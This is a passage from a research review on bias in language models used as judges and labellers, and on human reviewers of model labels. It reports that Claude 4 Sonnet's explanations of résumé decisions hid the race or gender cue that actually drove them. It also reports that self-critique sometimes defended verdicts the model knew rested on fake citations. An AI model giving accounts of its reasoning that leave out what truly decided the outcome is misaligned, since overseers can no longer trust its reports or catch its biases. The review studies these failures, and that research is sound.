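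Naming the bias had its largest effect on Gemma 4, which had been choosing wrong answers that contained invented academic citations. Its accuracy on those items rose from 0.510 to 0.748. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models in percent, except for the order of answers, where it gives the average percentage of verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped.

| Irrelevant cue | Ordinary prompt | Bias named | Self-critique |
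|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| Order of answers | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| Claimed majority opinion | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |

A reminder that named the bias raised the score in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, left one unchanged and lowered seven, none by more than two percentage points. About two-thirds of the total gain came from the authority items. Self-critique scored higher than the ordinary prompt in 20 combinations and higher than the reminder in 15, but it needs extra calls to the model.

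With the ordinary prompt, Claude misjudged 106 items with invented citations. The reminder corrected 62 of them and self-critique only 28. Self-critique did worse because Claude had already chosen an answer and often defended it, whereas the reminder came before the choice. In a typical failure, the critique identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still described the verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

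The authority test may overstate how well the reminder works. The fake citations were always in the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The same problem affects the tests of confident wording and formatting. Putting the fake citations in the correct answer half the time would show whether the reminder makes a judge ignore citations or distrust them. Yin and colleagues also note that their three new tests used factual questions with clear answers, so the results may not apply to subjective tasks.

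### Rubrics, reasoning and swapped order

Soumik used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a public collection with human preferences, to compare strategies that change the judge's task. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge agreed with the human choice.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
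| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Five of the 20 comparisons with the basic prompt showed a statistically significant improvement before correction for the number of comparisons. Three remained significant after it: reasoning for Claude, and all three strategies together for Claude and for Gemini Flash. The rubric alone didn't produce a significant gain for any judge. But it was a weak test of specific coding rules, because it used broad criteria such as accuracy and clarity, and the judge could disregard its own scores when choosing a winner.

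Strategies that increased agreement with people did not always reduce bias. Using all three strategies raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but its preference for formatted answers rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted answer. Reasoning alone reduced that preference to 0.49.

Asking for a verdict in both orders can also discard correct verdicts. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, which is reasonable if the answers are about equally good. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, this rule lowered every judge's agreement with the correct choice. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73% to 62%.

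### How models compare with people

Some explanations for why reminders don't work well on people also seem to apply to models. Like a person, a model that receives a reminder has no measure of how much the cue changed its answer, so its correction may be too small or too large. Expectations can also influence how vague items are rated. In the party-name experiment, the statements most likely to change label when a party name was added were those that models had labelled neutral without one.

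A model's written reasons can omit a cue that influenced its decision, as a person's can. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned either. For one résumé, the stated reason for passing one version was the applicant's long experience, and the stated reason for failing the other was that most of that experience was in government and the military.

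Other explanations drawn from human raters have less support for models. People tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, but Yin and colleagues found no sign of this when Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed verdicts. Its accuracy after the review differed by less than one percentage point depending on whether the prompt attributed the verdict to Claude or to another model. When a model's answers overshoot after a reminder, it may simply have corrected by the wrong amount, so there is no need to assume that it resents the reminder.

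The biggest practical difference from human raters is that a model can judge an item again with no memory of having seen it. When Christian and Mazor asked for a judgement based only on the masked text, the original was still in the conversation, and the answers stayed far from those given without seeing it. A new prompt that leaves out the original solves this, so a project can test a model on the same items with and without a cue, or in both orders.

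Such tests are also cheap. Soumik puts the cost of judging one pair with Gemini Flash, using all three strategies, at about a tenth of a cent, so a trial of a remedy with 1,000 items in each of its four cells would cost about $4. But running one model ten times, like asking one person ten times, reduces the noise in the judgments and not the bias.

Masking has the same weakness for models as for people, because other details can reveal what was masked. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The average gap reached 7.6 points for Mistral. Editing the model's representation of race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was largely responsible, although the universities may also differ in prestige.

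### People who check a model's labels

Projects often have a model suggest labels for people to correct, which makes the suggestion itself a cue. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers tagged the themes in excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, and others saw none.

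The suggestions did not make workers faster. In the New York task, workers took about 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and often adopted the suggested labels, which changed the overall distribution of labels.

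This also makes the model look better than it is. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose significantly. To measure how good its model is, a project therefore needs some labels from people who haven't seen the model's suggestions. Those labels would also help show whether a bias in the model has passed into the reviewed data.

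In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how reviewers miss errors in a task with known answers. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. They told participants in the instructions that the figures came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

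Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggested figure. This extra work made them reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, but the requirement could still do harm if missed errors were the more serious mistake. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and neither did making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect.

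Reviewers caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the task's rules to spot. Neither this experiment nor Schroeder and colleagues' varied an irrelevant cue such as an author's name. But a label that reflects a party's reputation will usually look plausible, so reviewers may be as likely to miss it as they were to miss the second kind of error.

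People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about these attitudes a week earlier. They couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. The advantage also depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and rejects 20% of correct labels, while a more trusting reviewer catches 60% and rejects 10%. If four labels in seven are wrong, as in this experiment, the sceptic is right more often (77% against 73%), but if only one in ten is wrong, the trusting reviewer is (87% against 80%).
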